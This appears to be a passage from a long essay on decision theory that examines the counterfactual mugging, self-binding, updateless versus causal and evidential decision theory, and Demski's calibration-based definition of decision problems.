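That step is easiest to test in a case where the agent gains nothing from having the right policy. Nesov (2009) describes such a case in *Counterfactual Mugging*. A trustworthy predictor tells the agent that it tossed a fair coin, which landed tails, and asks her for $100. If the coin had landed heads, the predictor would have given her $10,000, provided it had predicted that she would pay on tails. She had never heard of the game and will never play it again.

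If the forecast is always right, the two policies have these prior expected values:

W(pay) = ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950

W(refuse) = $0

Once the agent knows that the coin landed tails, paying has an expected value of −$100 and refusing has one of $0. A UDT agent still pays, but CDT and EDT agents refuse unless they think they might be the predictor's simulation.

The bet on a coin for $2 and $1 had the same structure, but Nesov rules out several explanations of why she should pay. She never agreed to play, and paying won't bring her better offers later. Nesov also stipulates that the coin is deterministic and that, if reality has other branches, it lands the same way in nearly all of them. Paying therefore helps only a version of her in a world she knows isn't the actual one.

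The conformist at the transparent boxes is already rich when she leaves the $1,000 behind, but an agent who pays in the counterfactual mugging has gained nothing from her policy. Out of 200 people who would pay if asked, about 100 receive $10,000 and are never asked, and the other 100 hand over $100 and receive nothing. The whole case for paying therefore rests on what the agent would have planned beforehand.

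A commenter on Nesov's post offers a more familiar version. A lottery has two $100 tickets left, one of which wins $10,000. You are out, so your friend Bob buys one for you, picks the wrong one, and asks for his $100 back. Other readers agree that you owe it to him, since the ticket was worth $5,000 when he bought it. But Bob did you a favour and you want him to do such favours again, and these reasons to repay him don't apply to Nesov's predictor. The prize in Bob's story also doesn't depend on whether you would have repaid him.

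### From wanting to be bound to acting as if bound

Nesov notes that if the agent had known about the game in advance, she could have signed a contract to lose $1,000 if she refused to pay. On tails, refusing would then cost her $1,000 and paying only $100, so CDT and EDT agents would pay too. In the actual case she has signed no such contract, so refusing costs her nothing.

Meacham distinguishes two meanings of "binding". It can mean an extra act, available at the time of planning, that leads to the same outcome as following the plan would. It can also mean willpower, the ability to carry out whatever one has planned. Willpower alone doesn't help an agent who sticks to CDT or EDT. If her plan agrees with her theory, she does what she would have done anyway. If the plan conflicts with her theory, she has to stop following the theory to carry it out, and she needs a reason to do that if she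 is to benefit.

Schwarz doubts that she can find one at the moment of choice. He compares binding to turning one's future self into an automaton that executes a plan. He is somewhat sympathetic to the idea that ideally rational agents need this ability, so he allows that a rational agent might end up one-boxing. But he thinks she wouldn't be *deciding* to one-box, because she would no longer be deciding anything. A causal decision theorist can therefore bind herself willingly and still deny that anyone free to choose should take one box.

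One commenter on Nesov's post replies that if you want to be the sort of person who does X when Y happens, then you had better do X when Y happens. This is true almost by definition, since someone who refuses to pay on tails was never the sort of person who would. But another commenter objects that the coin has already landed. Being such a person was worth $4,950 before the toss, but it costs $100 after the coin lands tails.

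One could also argue that in a deterministic world the agent was always going to do what she ends up doing, so she was effectively committed even if she never made an explicit commitment. This helps in Newcomb's problem if the predictor is perfect, because she can take one box and be sure of finding the million. In the counterfactual mugging, she can conclude only that a counterpart would have been paid if the coin had landed heads.

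Viger, Hoefer and Viger (2019), in *The philosopher's paradox*, defend one-boxing by appealing to the coherence of a rational person's intentions over time. They compare a decision to a golf swing, which needs a follow-through after the ball has been hit. On their account, this coherence links the agent's choice to the prediction through a common cause. The comparison suits someone who already intended to one-box when the predictor studied her. It doesn't suit an agent who first hears of the game after the coin has landed, because she has no earlier intention to carry out.

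The principle that rational agents are dynamically consistent is open to dispute. The philosopher Brian Hedden thinks we should judge a person's earlier and later selves much as we judge different people. Two people can predictably do worse than they would have by cooperating, as two CDT agents do in the prisoner's dilemma, without either being irrational. If a person's selves at different times are like different people in this respect, she can predictably lose by changing her mind without being irrational at any point.

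Schwarz's case Middle Knowledge also gives causal decision theorists a reason of their own to doubt the principle. An agent must choose between two doors. The left door leads to a box containing $7. The right door leads to two opaque boxes, one black and one white, and she must take one of them. A psychologist has worked out which one she would take, and has put $10 in that box and nothing in the other. She has no idea which box that is. By causal reasoning, the plans "right door, black box" and "right door, white box" are each worth $5, because the $10 is equally likely to be in either box, so the best plan is to go left for $7. Yet going through the right door is worth $10, since whichever box she takes will be the one with the money.

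Here the agent gains $3 by ignoring the best plan and choosing the best first step. This doesn't happen to a UDT agent, because she treats the psychologist's prediction as varying with her policy and values either plan for the right door at $10. The case therefore doesn't count against UDT. But a causal decision theorist already has to accept that some best plans don't consist of best acts, so she can consistently reject the third premise.

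### A mugging on both sides of the coin

In the original mugging, a critic can attribute the agent's loss to bad luck. Some defenders of paying therefore use a symmetrical version. The predictor asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then gives the agent $10,000 if it predicts that she would also have paid had the coin landed the other way. A UDT agent gains $9,900 either way. An agent who treats what she would have done on the other result as fixed considers only the $100 cost, so she refuses however the coin lands and gets nothing.

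This is a good reply to anyone who claims that what an agent would do in other epistemic states can never matter to her. But she can also pay in this game without caring about a self who doesn't exist. If she expects to reason the same way on heads and on tails, paying on heads is strong evidence that she would have paid on tails, and she receives the $10,000 in the actual world. An EDT agent can therefore pay here for her own benefit and still refuse in Nesov's game.

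One could weaken that evidence by asking for $100 on heads and $200 on tails, so that she might pay one price and not the other. An agent who chooses a policy for both outcomes still gets $9,900 or $9,800 without inferring one choice from the other. This counts in favour of evaluating policies, but the money still goes to the person who pays. In Nesov's game the person who pays doesn't get the money, so an agent can accept the argument for policies in the symmetrical version and still keep her $100 in Nesov's.

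### What a CDT agent would turn herself into

An agent who can rewrite how she makes decisions doesn't need a contract to bind her to a plan. Yudkowsky argues that CDT and EDT agents with this ability would choose to imitate a timeless agent on a large class of problems. Some people take this as a sign that the standard theories are defective, since their own followers would abandon them. The LessWrong post *Newcomb's Problem standard positions* counts it as a merit of its author's view that agents who follow it "see no need to modify their own source code".

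But a CDT agent would not turn herself into a UDT agent, because she evaluates any change to herself by its causal effects. Suppose she rewrites herself on Tuesday. If a predictor will scan her on Wednesday, the scan will reflect her new disposition, so she makes herself one-box against that predictor. She cannot change a scan made on Monday, so she leaves herself disposed to two-box against a predictor who scanned her then.

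After rewriting herself on Tuesday, the agent one-boxes only when the prediction is based on what she was like after the change. If a forecast made on Thursday uses a scan from Monday, she still takes both boxes. The same limit applies to copies. If she and her twin separated on Monday, rewriting herself doesn't change him, so she still takes the $1,000 instead of sending him the million. Meacham mentions the extreme case, in which the predictor makes its forecast before the agent is born and she cannot bind herself in time.

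In the counterfactual mugging, the wiki article distinguishes the moments at which an agent might be asked to commit herself:

| When the agent can commit | CDT | EDT | UDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the predictor copies her for its simulation | Pays | Pays | Pays |
| After the copying, before she learns how the coin landed | Refuses | Pays | Pays |
| After she learns that it landed tails | Refuses | Refuses | Pays |

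A CDT agent stops wanting to commit once the copy exists, because she can no longer influence it. An EDT agent keeps wanting to commit until she sees the coin, as long as she regards her choice as good evidence of what the copy does.

An EDT agent who rewrites herself therefore comes closer to UDT than a CDT agent who does the same. Her new policy is evidence even about a prediction made before her birth, so she can plan to one-box against any predictor, including one that will show her the million. But she chooses the policy using what she knows when she rewrites herself, rather than planning as if she had never learned it.

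### Which earlier self decides

Just after seeing the coin land tails, the agent would have planned to refuse to pay. By the time she reaches for her wallet, that moment is also in the past, so anyone who tells her to act as she would earlier have wished has to specify which earlier time they mean.

DiGiovanni argues that an agent should use the probabilities she has when she makes a commitment to decide what to commit to. If she can commit before the coin lands, she should commit to paying, but if she is "born into" the mugging, she should refuse. On this view, her refusal is not a mistake, because she never committed to paying.

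Wei Dai raised a difficulty for this answer. Suppose DiGiovanni resolves in 2024 to become updateless one day, using his 2024 prior. When that day comes, he could reflect that at fifteen he would have made the same resolution, with the prior he had then, if he had heard of updateless decision theory. If it was only an accident that he hadn't, why not act as if he had? Someone else in the discussion asked whether anyone would want their ten-year-old self to have that power. DiGiovanni replied that the plans a hypothetical earlier self would have made don't show a mistake from one's present perspective.

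The choice of prior can decide whether the agent should pay. A commenter on Nesov's post imagines a rival predictor that gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Nesov's. Let p be the agent's prior probability of meeting the rival instead. A policy of paying is then worth (1 − p) × $4,950, and a policy of refusing is worth p × $10,000, so paying is better only when

p < 4,950 / 14,950, or about 33%.

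If she put p at 50% when she was fifteen and at 10% when she was thirty, the two earlier selves give her opposite instructions, even when she is certain that she has met Nesov's predictor. Schwarz uses Newcomb's Revenge to make a similar objection to binding oneself in advance to one-box. One of his readers answers that people reward trustworthy characters all the time, while vengeful demons are rare. That estimate is sensible but relies on experience that a very early self wouldn't have.

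Meacham considers three starting points for his policy-based theory. The first is the agent's first actual degrees of belief, which he finds arbitrary because it is unclear why her first beliefs should count for more than her last. The second, which he prefers, is the degrees of belief she ought to have if she had no evidence. The third is the initial beliefs of an ideal person in her situation. The last two options don't depend on the fifteen-year-old's beliefs, but they require the agent to honour a plan made from a position she may never have occupied.

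The problem is harder when a mathematical fact replaces the coin. Suppose the predictor asks for the money because a distant digit of pi is odd, and would have rewarded her if it had been even. To want to pay, she has to imagine knowing the rules without knowing the digit. But she may have learned the digit before the rules, in which case she was never in that position. An ideal reasoner with no evidence about the world might still know the digit, and would then see no point in paying.

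Some people ask why an agent should follow her initial beliefs when she has better ones now. Meacham replies that if they mean that only maximising expected utility by one's current beliefs is reasonable, they are assuming the standard theory. He thinks a theory like his is justified to the extent that it gives intuitively correct advice. This answers the charge of irrationality, but the theory's justification no longer comes from dynamic consistency. The counterfactual mugging then becomes evidence against the theory for anyone who finds it obvious that the agent should keep her $100.

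### Keeping faith with a past self

A proposal from July 2026 would keep updateless conduct but drop the claim that it is rational. Decision theory would still study which choices are rational, while a separate "commitment theory" would study how people should force their future selves to be irrational.

The proposal starts from blackmail, where everyone agrees that a person who can commit in advance to not paying should do so. It generalises this into the claim that people should commit, as soon as possible, to always doing what it would have been good to have committed to. Someone who has made this commitment pays the driver after her rescue from the desert out of loyalty to her past self, though she can see that paying gains her nothing. In the bomb case, she takes Left, weeping and wishing she could take Right.

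The proposal compares this to telling yourself in the evening to get up early, which can get you out of bed the next morning even if you don't feel like it. It acknowledges that whether anyone could keep such a resolution at the cost of her life is an empirical question.

This preserves nearly all of UDT's practical advice without requiring anyone to believe that she can change the past. It is also compatible with Guaranteed Payoffs as a principle of rational choice. It does not settle how predictions depend on policies, since an agent still has to work out what an earlier commitment would have achieved, and CDT and EDT agents can disagree about that.

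The proposal gives up the claim that leaving the $1,000 is rational for an agent who can see the million. Schwarz could accept all its claims about the value of binding. The proposal also doesn't help an agent who hasn't yet made the commitment. If she first hears of the idea while the predictor is waiting for its $100, adopting it then only costs her $100.

The proposal calls the general commitment tautologically good, but a commitment can be good only by the standards its maker holds when she makes it. A CDT agent would exclude from her commitment any predictions based on scans taken before she made it. The proposal's defense is that hardly anyone has had their earlier self predicted accurately enough for this to matter. That is probably true of humans, but the agreement with UDT then depends on a fact about the world.

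Loyalty to a past self is also an ambiguous motive. If breaking her resolution would distress the agent more than losing $100, paying has the higher expected value even after she updates, so even a CDT agent pays, as a grateful hitchhiker does. Otherwise, she pays only because her old resolution still controls her, which makes her the automaton Schwarz described.

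## Whether theories of acts and theories of policies answer the same question

Separating rational choice from commitment is one way to reconcile the two sides. A simpler way is to say that they are answering different questions. Someone looking at two full boxes could then say that taking both is the best act and that leaving the small one is part of the best policy.

The difference between acts and policies isn't enough to reconcile the two kinds of theory, because an agent who ranks policies but conditions on the million she sees still takes both boxes. Anyone reconciling them this way must add that we evaluate policies from an earlier standpoint.

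### Standards for acts and methods of choosing

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill reconciles the two kinds of theory by borrowing a distinction from moral philosophy, where people evaluate characters, motives and rules as well as acts. A *criterion of rightness* is the standard an act must meet to be right. A *decision procedure* is the method an agent uses to choose. In chess, checkmate decides who wins, but a player who thinks only about checkmate will play badly. She will play better if she uses rules of thumb, such as that a rook is worth more than a bishop. Similarly, a utilitarian may do more good by almost never lying than by calculating the consequences of every lie.

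MacAskill thinks CDT and EDT are criteria of rightness for acts. Yudkowsky and Soares mostly argue about which theory would earn an agent the most over her lifetime, which is a question about decision procedures. On this reading, FDT evaluates acts only indirectly, by whether they fit the best procedure, so it isn't a rival to CDT and EDT.

MacAskill also doubts that FDT is the best procedure. No human brain could carry out its calculations all day, so people are better off with rough rules. The best procedure also depends on the world and on what the person judging it knows. If a long-dead predictor had filled the opaque box for MacAskill's daughter, MacAskill would want her to follow EDT or FDT as long as he didn't know what was inside, but CDT if he knew and she didn't.

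### Global CDT

MacAskill's alternative is *global expected utility theory*, on which the right act, rule, character or anything else is the one that maximises expected utility. Global CDT measures expected utility by causal effects. On this view, defecting is the right act in the prisoner's dilemma, assuming that the other player would use the money poorly. But it may still be right to be the sort of person who cooperates, for example because she will play repeatedly or because others can read her character. MacAskill rejects the label "rational irrationality" for this because the disposition is rational but the act of cooperating is irrational, so no single thing is both.

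Global CDT gives many of the same verdicts on character as UDT, but not all of them. In the earlier example of two distant copies of a program, each can send the other $1,000,000 or take $1,000 for itself. Neither copy's character affects the other's, so by causal standards a disposition to send the money costs a copy $1,000 and brings it nothing. Global CDT therefore recommends being an agent who takes the $1,000, while UDT recommends being one who sends the $1,000,000. The two theories disagree about which policy is best, and saying that one is about acts doesn't remove that disagreement.

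An evidential standard for policies would fit UDT better. Demski reports that Daniel Herrmann seems to think UDT applies EDT's standard to policies and so answers a different question from EDT.

Even if everyone agreed on the best policy, the agent in front of two full boxes would still have to choose an act. Global CDT prescribes taking both. Defenders of UDT think she should leave the $1,000, even if she never committed to doing so. On their reading, the two theories prescribe different acts for the same epistemic state. The theories would not conflict if UDT only ranked policies and did not prescribe acting on the best one, so MacAskill's reconciliation works only if UDT's defenders give up their claims about acts.

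### Acts, policies and agents

In *Action theory is not policy theory is not agent theory*, Cole Wyeth distinguishes three kinds of theory. An action theory evaluates acts and treats the agent as separate from the rest of the world. A policy theory is for finding the best policy when the environment may read that policy directly, as a sequel, *What makes a theory of intelligence useful*, puts it. An agent theory is for working out which agent would be best to build, given that it will have limited computing power and a body that can break.

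Wyeth finds the debate between CDT and EDT silly, partly because he classes CDT as an action theory and EDT as sometimes a policy theory. In a series of decisions, an agent who follows EDT can condition on her next act or on her whole policy. The difference matters when both boxes are transparent, but it can't explain why CDT and EDT disagree when one box is opaque. The agent then makes only one choice, so conditioning on the act or on the policy gives the same expected payoffs, $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing.

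Wyeth ranks the three kinds of theory from action theory, the most simplified, to agent theory, the most fundamental, whereas MacAskill treats them as answers to separate questions. An agent theory should settle whether CDT or EDT is better, but nobody has a complete one. Wyeth also finds the assumptions of policy theory odd, since an environment that can read an agent's policy might just as well read the program that produces it.

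His answer to Newcomb's problem depends on whether the question is what to do or what kind of agent to build. He would one-box because he thinks there is about a 50% chance he is in the predictor's simulation, and he would two-box if he knew he wasn't. But he thinks anyone designing an agent for a universe full of such predictors should make it one-box. He adds that the best thing to build might not be intelligent at all. It might be a boat, if a flood is coming. A boat isn't rational, so there is at least some difference between asking what to build and asking what it is rational to do.

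### Causal agents with different preferences

Schwarz thinks a designer could get many of the benefits of a good policy without using a theory of policies. A CDT agent who cares about her twin's sentence stays silent in the prisoner's dilemma. Schwarz deals with blackmail by giving the victim pride. In his example, refusing to pay exposes both the blackmailer and the victim, and a proud victim would prefer that to submitting.

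With the earlier figures, exposure costs the victim $100,000 and the blackmailer demands $1. If the victim values ruining the blackmailer at more than $99,999, refusing has the higher updated expected value for him. A blackmailer who knows this won't blackmail him.

Pride is less flexible than a policy, however. A proud victim also refuses a blackmailer who threatens everyone regardless of how they would respond, whereas a UDT agent would pay that blackmailer the dollar. Pride also changes the victim's preferences, and therefore what counts as success for him. If someone blackmails him anyway, he loses $100,000 but gets revenge, which he wanted more than the money, so whether he has done well depends on whether we judge by his preferences or his designer's.

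A designer could make a CDT agent one-box by making her dislike taking the small box more than she values the $1,000 in it. A predictor who foresaw her choice would usually give her the million. But this wouldn't show that one-boxing is rational for someone who only wants money. A designer who cares only about results can get them by changing either the agent's theory or her preferences, so we can't tell from good results which theory is correct.

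### Demski's definition of a decision problem

Demski thinks the theories really conflict, and that the reconciliation depends on a poor definition of a decision problem. He had already told MacAskill that anyone who states a problem should have in mind a way of putting agents into it, and he has since made this more precise.

A *decision-point* consists of an agent's epistemic state, including her probabilities and utilities, and the acts open to her, which is all an adviser would need to apply CDT or EDT. A *decision procedure* is a function that takes a decision-point and returns an act. Demski defines a *decision problem* as a function that takes a whole decision procedure and returns an outcome, possibly with some randomness. It can call the procedure on several decision-points and use the answers, but it can't inspect how the procedure reached them. This rules out problems that reward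 agents for the theory they hold, which definitions of a fair problem also try to exclude.

The transparent-box problem under rule A can be written as such a function:

1. Call the procedure on the epistemic state of seeing a full large box, and record its choice.
2. Fill the large box with a probability of 99% if the choice was to one-box, and 1% if it was to two-box.
3. Call the procedure on what the agent actually sees, and pay her accordingly.

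We can use this function to calculate the average payoff of any procedure. CDT averages $11,000 and UDT $990,010. A description of the agent looking at a full box covers only one of the situations that can arise in step 3, and it leaves out how she got there.

The Smoking Lesion is harder to write in this way. Suppose that half of all agents have the lesion, and that we tell each agent that smokers nearly always have it. A CDT agent smokes whether or not she has the lesion. Among CDT agents, then, only half of the smokers have it, and their cancer rate is

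½ × 99% + ½ × 1% = 50%

The agent believes that a smoker's risk is 99%. If she knows that she follows CDT, she can't believe both that the statistics are right and that they apply to her. Demski concludes that one can't consistently put a CDT agent into the problem.

The description is also wrong about EDT agents. They refrain because they think that abstainers have a 1% risk of cancer, but half of them have the lesion, so their risk is 50% too. Told that their own choices carry no information about the lesion, they would smoke. (An EDT agent who never smokes can't calculate the value of smoking, so Demski suggests supposing that every act occasionally happens by accident.)

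If Demski is right, this affects the choice between versions of UDT. The lesion was the main reason not to read Pr(E | π) as an ordinary conditional probability. Without it, updateless EDT no longer faces its best-known counterexample, and Yudkowsky and Soares lose a case in which FDT was supposed to do better than EDT.

### Two kinds of calibration

Demski needs a condition that accepts the transparent boxes and rejects the lesion. A decision problem is *observation-calibrated* for a procedure if the agent's probabilities after each observation match the true probabilities given that observation and her use of the procedure. Her utility estimates must be accurate in the same way. The condition doesn't apply to observations with no chance of occurring, and it allows a predictor to ask what the agent would do after an observation she never actually makes.

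Under rule A, an agent who sees a full box is correctly certain that it is full, whichever procedure she uses. If the predictor never errs, two-boxers never see a full box, so the condition doesn't apply to what they believe on seeing one. The predictor considers what they would do in a situation they won't reach, but nobody misinforms them about the situation they are in. In the Smoking Lesion, by contrast, the agent is misinformed about the choice she faces.

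*Subjective-state calibration* is stricter because it also covers the predictor's hypothetical questions. Whenever the problem calls the procedure on an epistemic state, real or imagined, the probabilities in that state must match the actual frequencies across such calls. Rule A then fails for a two-boxer, because the predictor always asks what she would do if she were certain that the box was full, but the box is full only 1% of the time. Satisfying the condition would require letting her know that she only *seems* to see a full box and may be part of the predictor's forecast.

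The difference is easiest to calculate in the counterfactual mugging. If the coin lands tails, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor imagines asking her and pays her $10,000 if she would have agreed. Her decision procedure runs once in either case.

| | Observation calibration | Subjective-state calibration |
|---|---|---|
| What she knows when asked | The coin landed tails | She seems to be facing the request |
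| Her probability of tails | 100% | 50% |
| Updated expected value of paying | −$100 | ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950 |

Under subjective-state calibration, the updated expected value of paying equals the prior expected value of the policy, so even a CDT agent pays if she cares how much money the real agent gets. The stricter condition thus favours updateful theories, because it excludes the problems in which an agent needs to ignore her evidence to do well.

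Demski prefers observation calibration, partly because the stricter condition requires a view about how to count imagined agents. Suppose that when the coin lands tails, the predictor also imagines making the request but does nothing with the answer. There are then three possible calls, one if the coin lands heads and two if it lands tails. An agent who gives each call equal weight lowers her probability of heads from one half to one third, although the extra imagined request doesn't affect anybody's money. Observation calibration gives the same result whether or not the predictor imagines this request.

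Demski also thinks observation calibration is more general. Adding possibilities to the model can turn almost any problem that meets the stricter condition into an observation-calibrated one. Converting in the other direction seems to require limits on what a predictor may imagine, though he says he could be persuaded that the two conditions are equally expressive.

He argues that the reconciliation fails if we accept observation calibration and judge procedures by their average results. CDT, EDT and UDT each supply a procedure, we can apply all three to the same problem, and UDT's procedure does best.

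### Whether an agent's epistemic states may work against each other

Demski's other argument is about what makes a collection of decisions the decisions of one agent. Living things have parts that serve common purposes, such as a heart that pumps blood. He thinks good advice to an agent shouldn't set her parts against each other. If CDT tells her to plan on leaving the small box and then to take it once she sees the million, her earlier and later states work against each other.

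To make this precise, he considers a test of Pareto optimality. A procedure fails the test if another procedure would be better from the standpoint of at least one of the agent's epistemic states and worse from none. Refusing to pay fails the test in the symmetrical version of the mugging, where an agent who would pay however the coin lands gains $9,900 either way.

However, refusing to pay passes in Nesov's original game if each epistemic state cares only about the world it is in. The agent who has seen tails loses $100 by paying, so switching to paying isn't an improvement for everyone. Taking both transparent boxes also passes, because an agent who sees the million would get $1,000 less under the conformist policy.

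Demski allows for this by suggesting that some facts, such as how the coin landed, be treated as part of an agent's uncertainty about what she ought to care about. She may then refuse to pay because she wants money in the real world, not in some other one. His approach gives ordinary UDT if she has the same aim and prior in all her epistemic states, and lets her update completely if her aims differ enough between them. He says he hasn't fully worked this out, but it already shows that a ban on internal conflict doesn't establish UDT by itself. One must first decide whether the agent who sees tails should care about what she would have received on heads.

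Coherence also creates a difficulty for UDT. Many arguments for maximising expected utility start from the idea that an agent's separate choices should be consistent with each other. But a UDT agent in effect makes only one choice, of a policy, so she has no other choices for it to be consistent with. She needs some other reason to rank policies by expected utility.

### Whether average results measure a choice

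Lewis rejected a requirement similar to calibration. He granted that the tickle defence shows that a fully rational agent can't face a Newcomb problem, if rationality includes self-knowledge. But he thought decision theory should also apply to people who are only partly rational, including those who don't know their own motives well.

Demski replies that a designer wouldn't build ignorance into an agent on purpose, and that even an agent who can't introspect should learn from experience how she tends to behave. He concedes that calibration isn't always realistic, since agents can be badly mistaken and may remain so even if they update on evidence. He would like to replace the condition with a theory of what agents can learn.

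His demand is reasonable when we compare theories by their results, because we shouldn't count a loss against a theory if false information caused it. But we can still ask what a misinformed agent should do. A traveller with an out-of-date timetable can choose sensibly or foolishly given what she believes, even if she misses her train either way. Lewis's question about the smoker is of this kind, and calling the problem miscalibrated doesn't answer it.

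Demski's definition also doesn't fully support his conclusion. If we run the transparent-box function many times for each theory, UDT does better on average across all the runs, but CDT does better among only those agents who have seen the million. The definition allows both comparisons and doesn't specify which one measures the choice the agent makes when she sees the full box.

Schwarz thinks that what an agent should choose doesn't normally depend on how she came to face the choice. He can accept that a complete description of a problem includes this history and still deny that it gives her a reason to leave the $1,000. MacAskill is likewise unconvinced that we should judge a decision-maker by how well she does in possible worlds she isn't in.

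Calibration doesn't help with Bomb either. The predictor has a tiny chance of error, so an agent who would take Left can find herself looking at a bomb and correctly believe it is there. If the simulated agent sees the same bomb and note, the problem can be observation-calibrated, and under UDT she should still take Left. Defending that choice requires appealing to the policy's average outcome, and MacAskill disputes that appeal.

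### The cost of needing a prior

Demski acknowledges a disadvantage of UDT that CDT and EDT don't share. For each observation-calibrated problem, UDT identifies the best procedure, but no single procedure is best in all of them. The decision problem doesn't specify which prior to use, so the agent has to supply one.

A biased coin shows why. Suppose that Nesov's predictor tosses a coin with probability p of landing heads. A policy of paying has a prior expected value of

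p × $10,000 − (1 − p) × $100

which is positive only if p is above about 0.99%. With a fair coin, the policy is worth $4,950. With a coin that lands heads once in 200 tosses, it is worth −$49.50. But once the agent has seen tails, her updated probability of tails is 100% in both games. If her epistemic state contains only her updated probabilities, the two decision-points look exactly the same, although UDT tells her to pay in one and refuse in the other. CDT and EDT agents refuse in both and don't need to know the coin's bias.

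The agent could remember the bias. Demski considers making the prior part of her epistemic state, alongside her updated beliefs. That works for a coin whose odds somebody has told her, but it doesn't determine what her prior should be in general, or which mathematical truths it should already include.

Demski looked at the mathematical side of this in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017). His agent uses a logical inductor, a process that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it runs. The agent chooses a policy using the probabilities from an early stage, and the policy specifies how to use the better probabilities available later. If the process runs for a million stages, for example, the agent might choose its policy after about 14, the natural logarithm of a million.

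This method can handle a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent has more computing power than the predictor, so she can calculate the prediction and work out what is in the opaque box. If she does this before choosing a policy, she has a reason to take both boxes, and the predictor can anticipate that. She does better by choosing her policy first. Under this method, she also pays in a counterfactual mugging decided by a digit of pi, as long as the digit is too hard for her to compute when she chooses her policy.

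It is hard to decide how early she should choose a policy. If she waits too long, she may already know the digit and refuse to pay, but if she chooses too soon, her probabilities may be so poor that she adopts a foolish policy. Demski called the method a "dirty hack" because it gives no principled way to pick the moment. Martín Soto, commenting on Demski's essay, argues that no general solution is possible because one would need to know in advance which information to update on. Finding that out requires either a lucky prior or a lot of thought, which already involves updating.

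Wyeth raises the same worry about facts of any kind. In *Pitfalls of Building UDT Agents*, he compares updatelessness to paying a tax in this universe for a hypothetical benefit in another, and says he would want the agents we build to keep updating at least until they know more than we do. In *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)*, he argues that consistency can be in tension with learning at the extremes. A UDT agent who starts with a bad prior can learn that it was bad, but she still weighs her policies by it.
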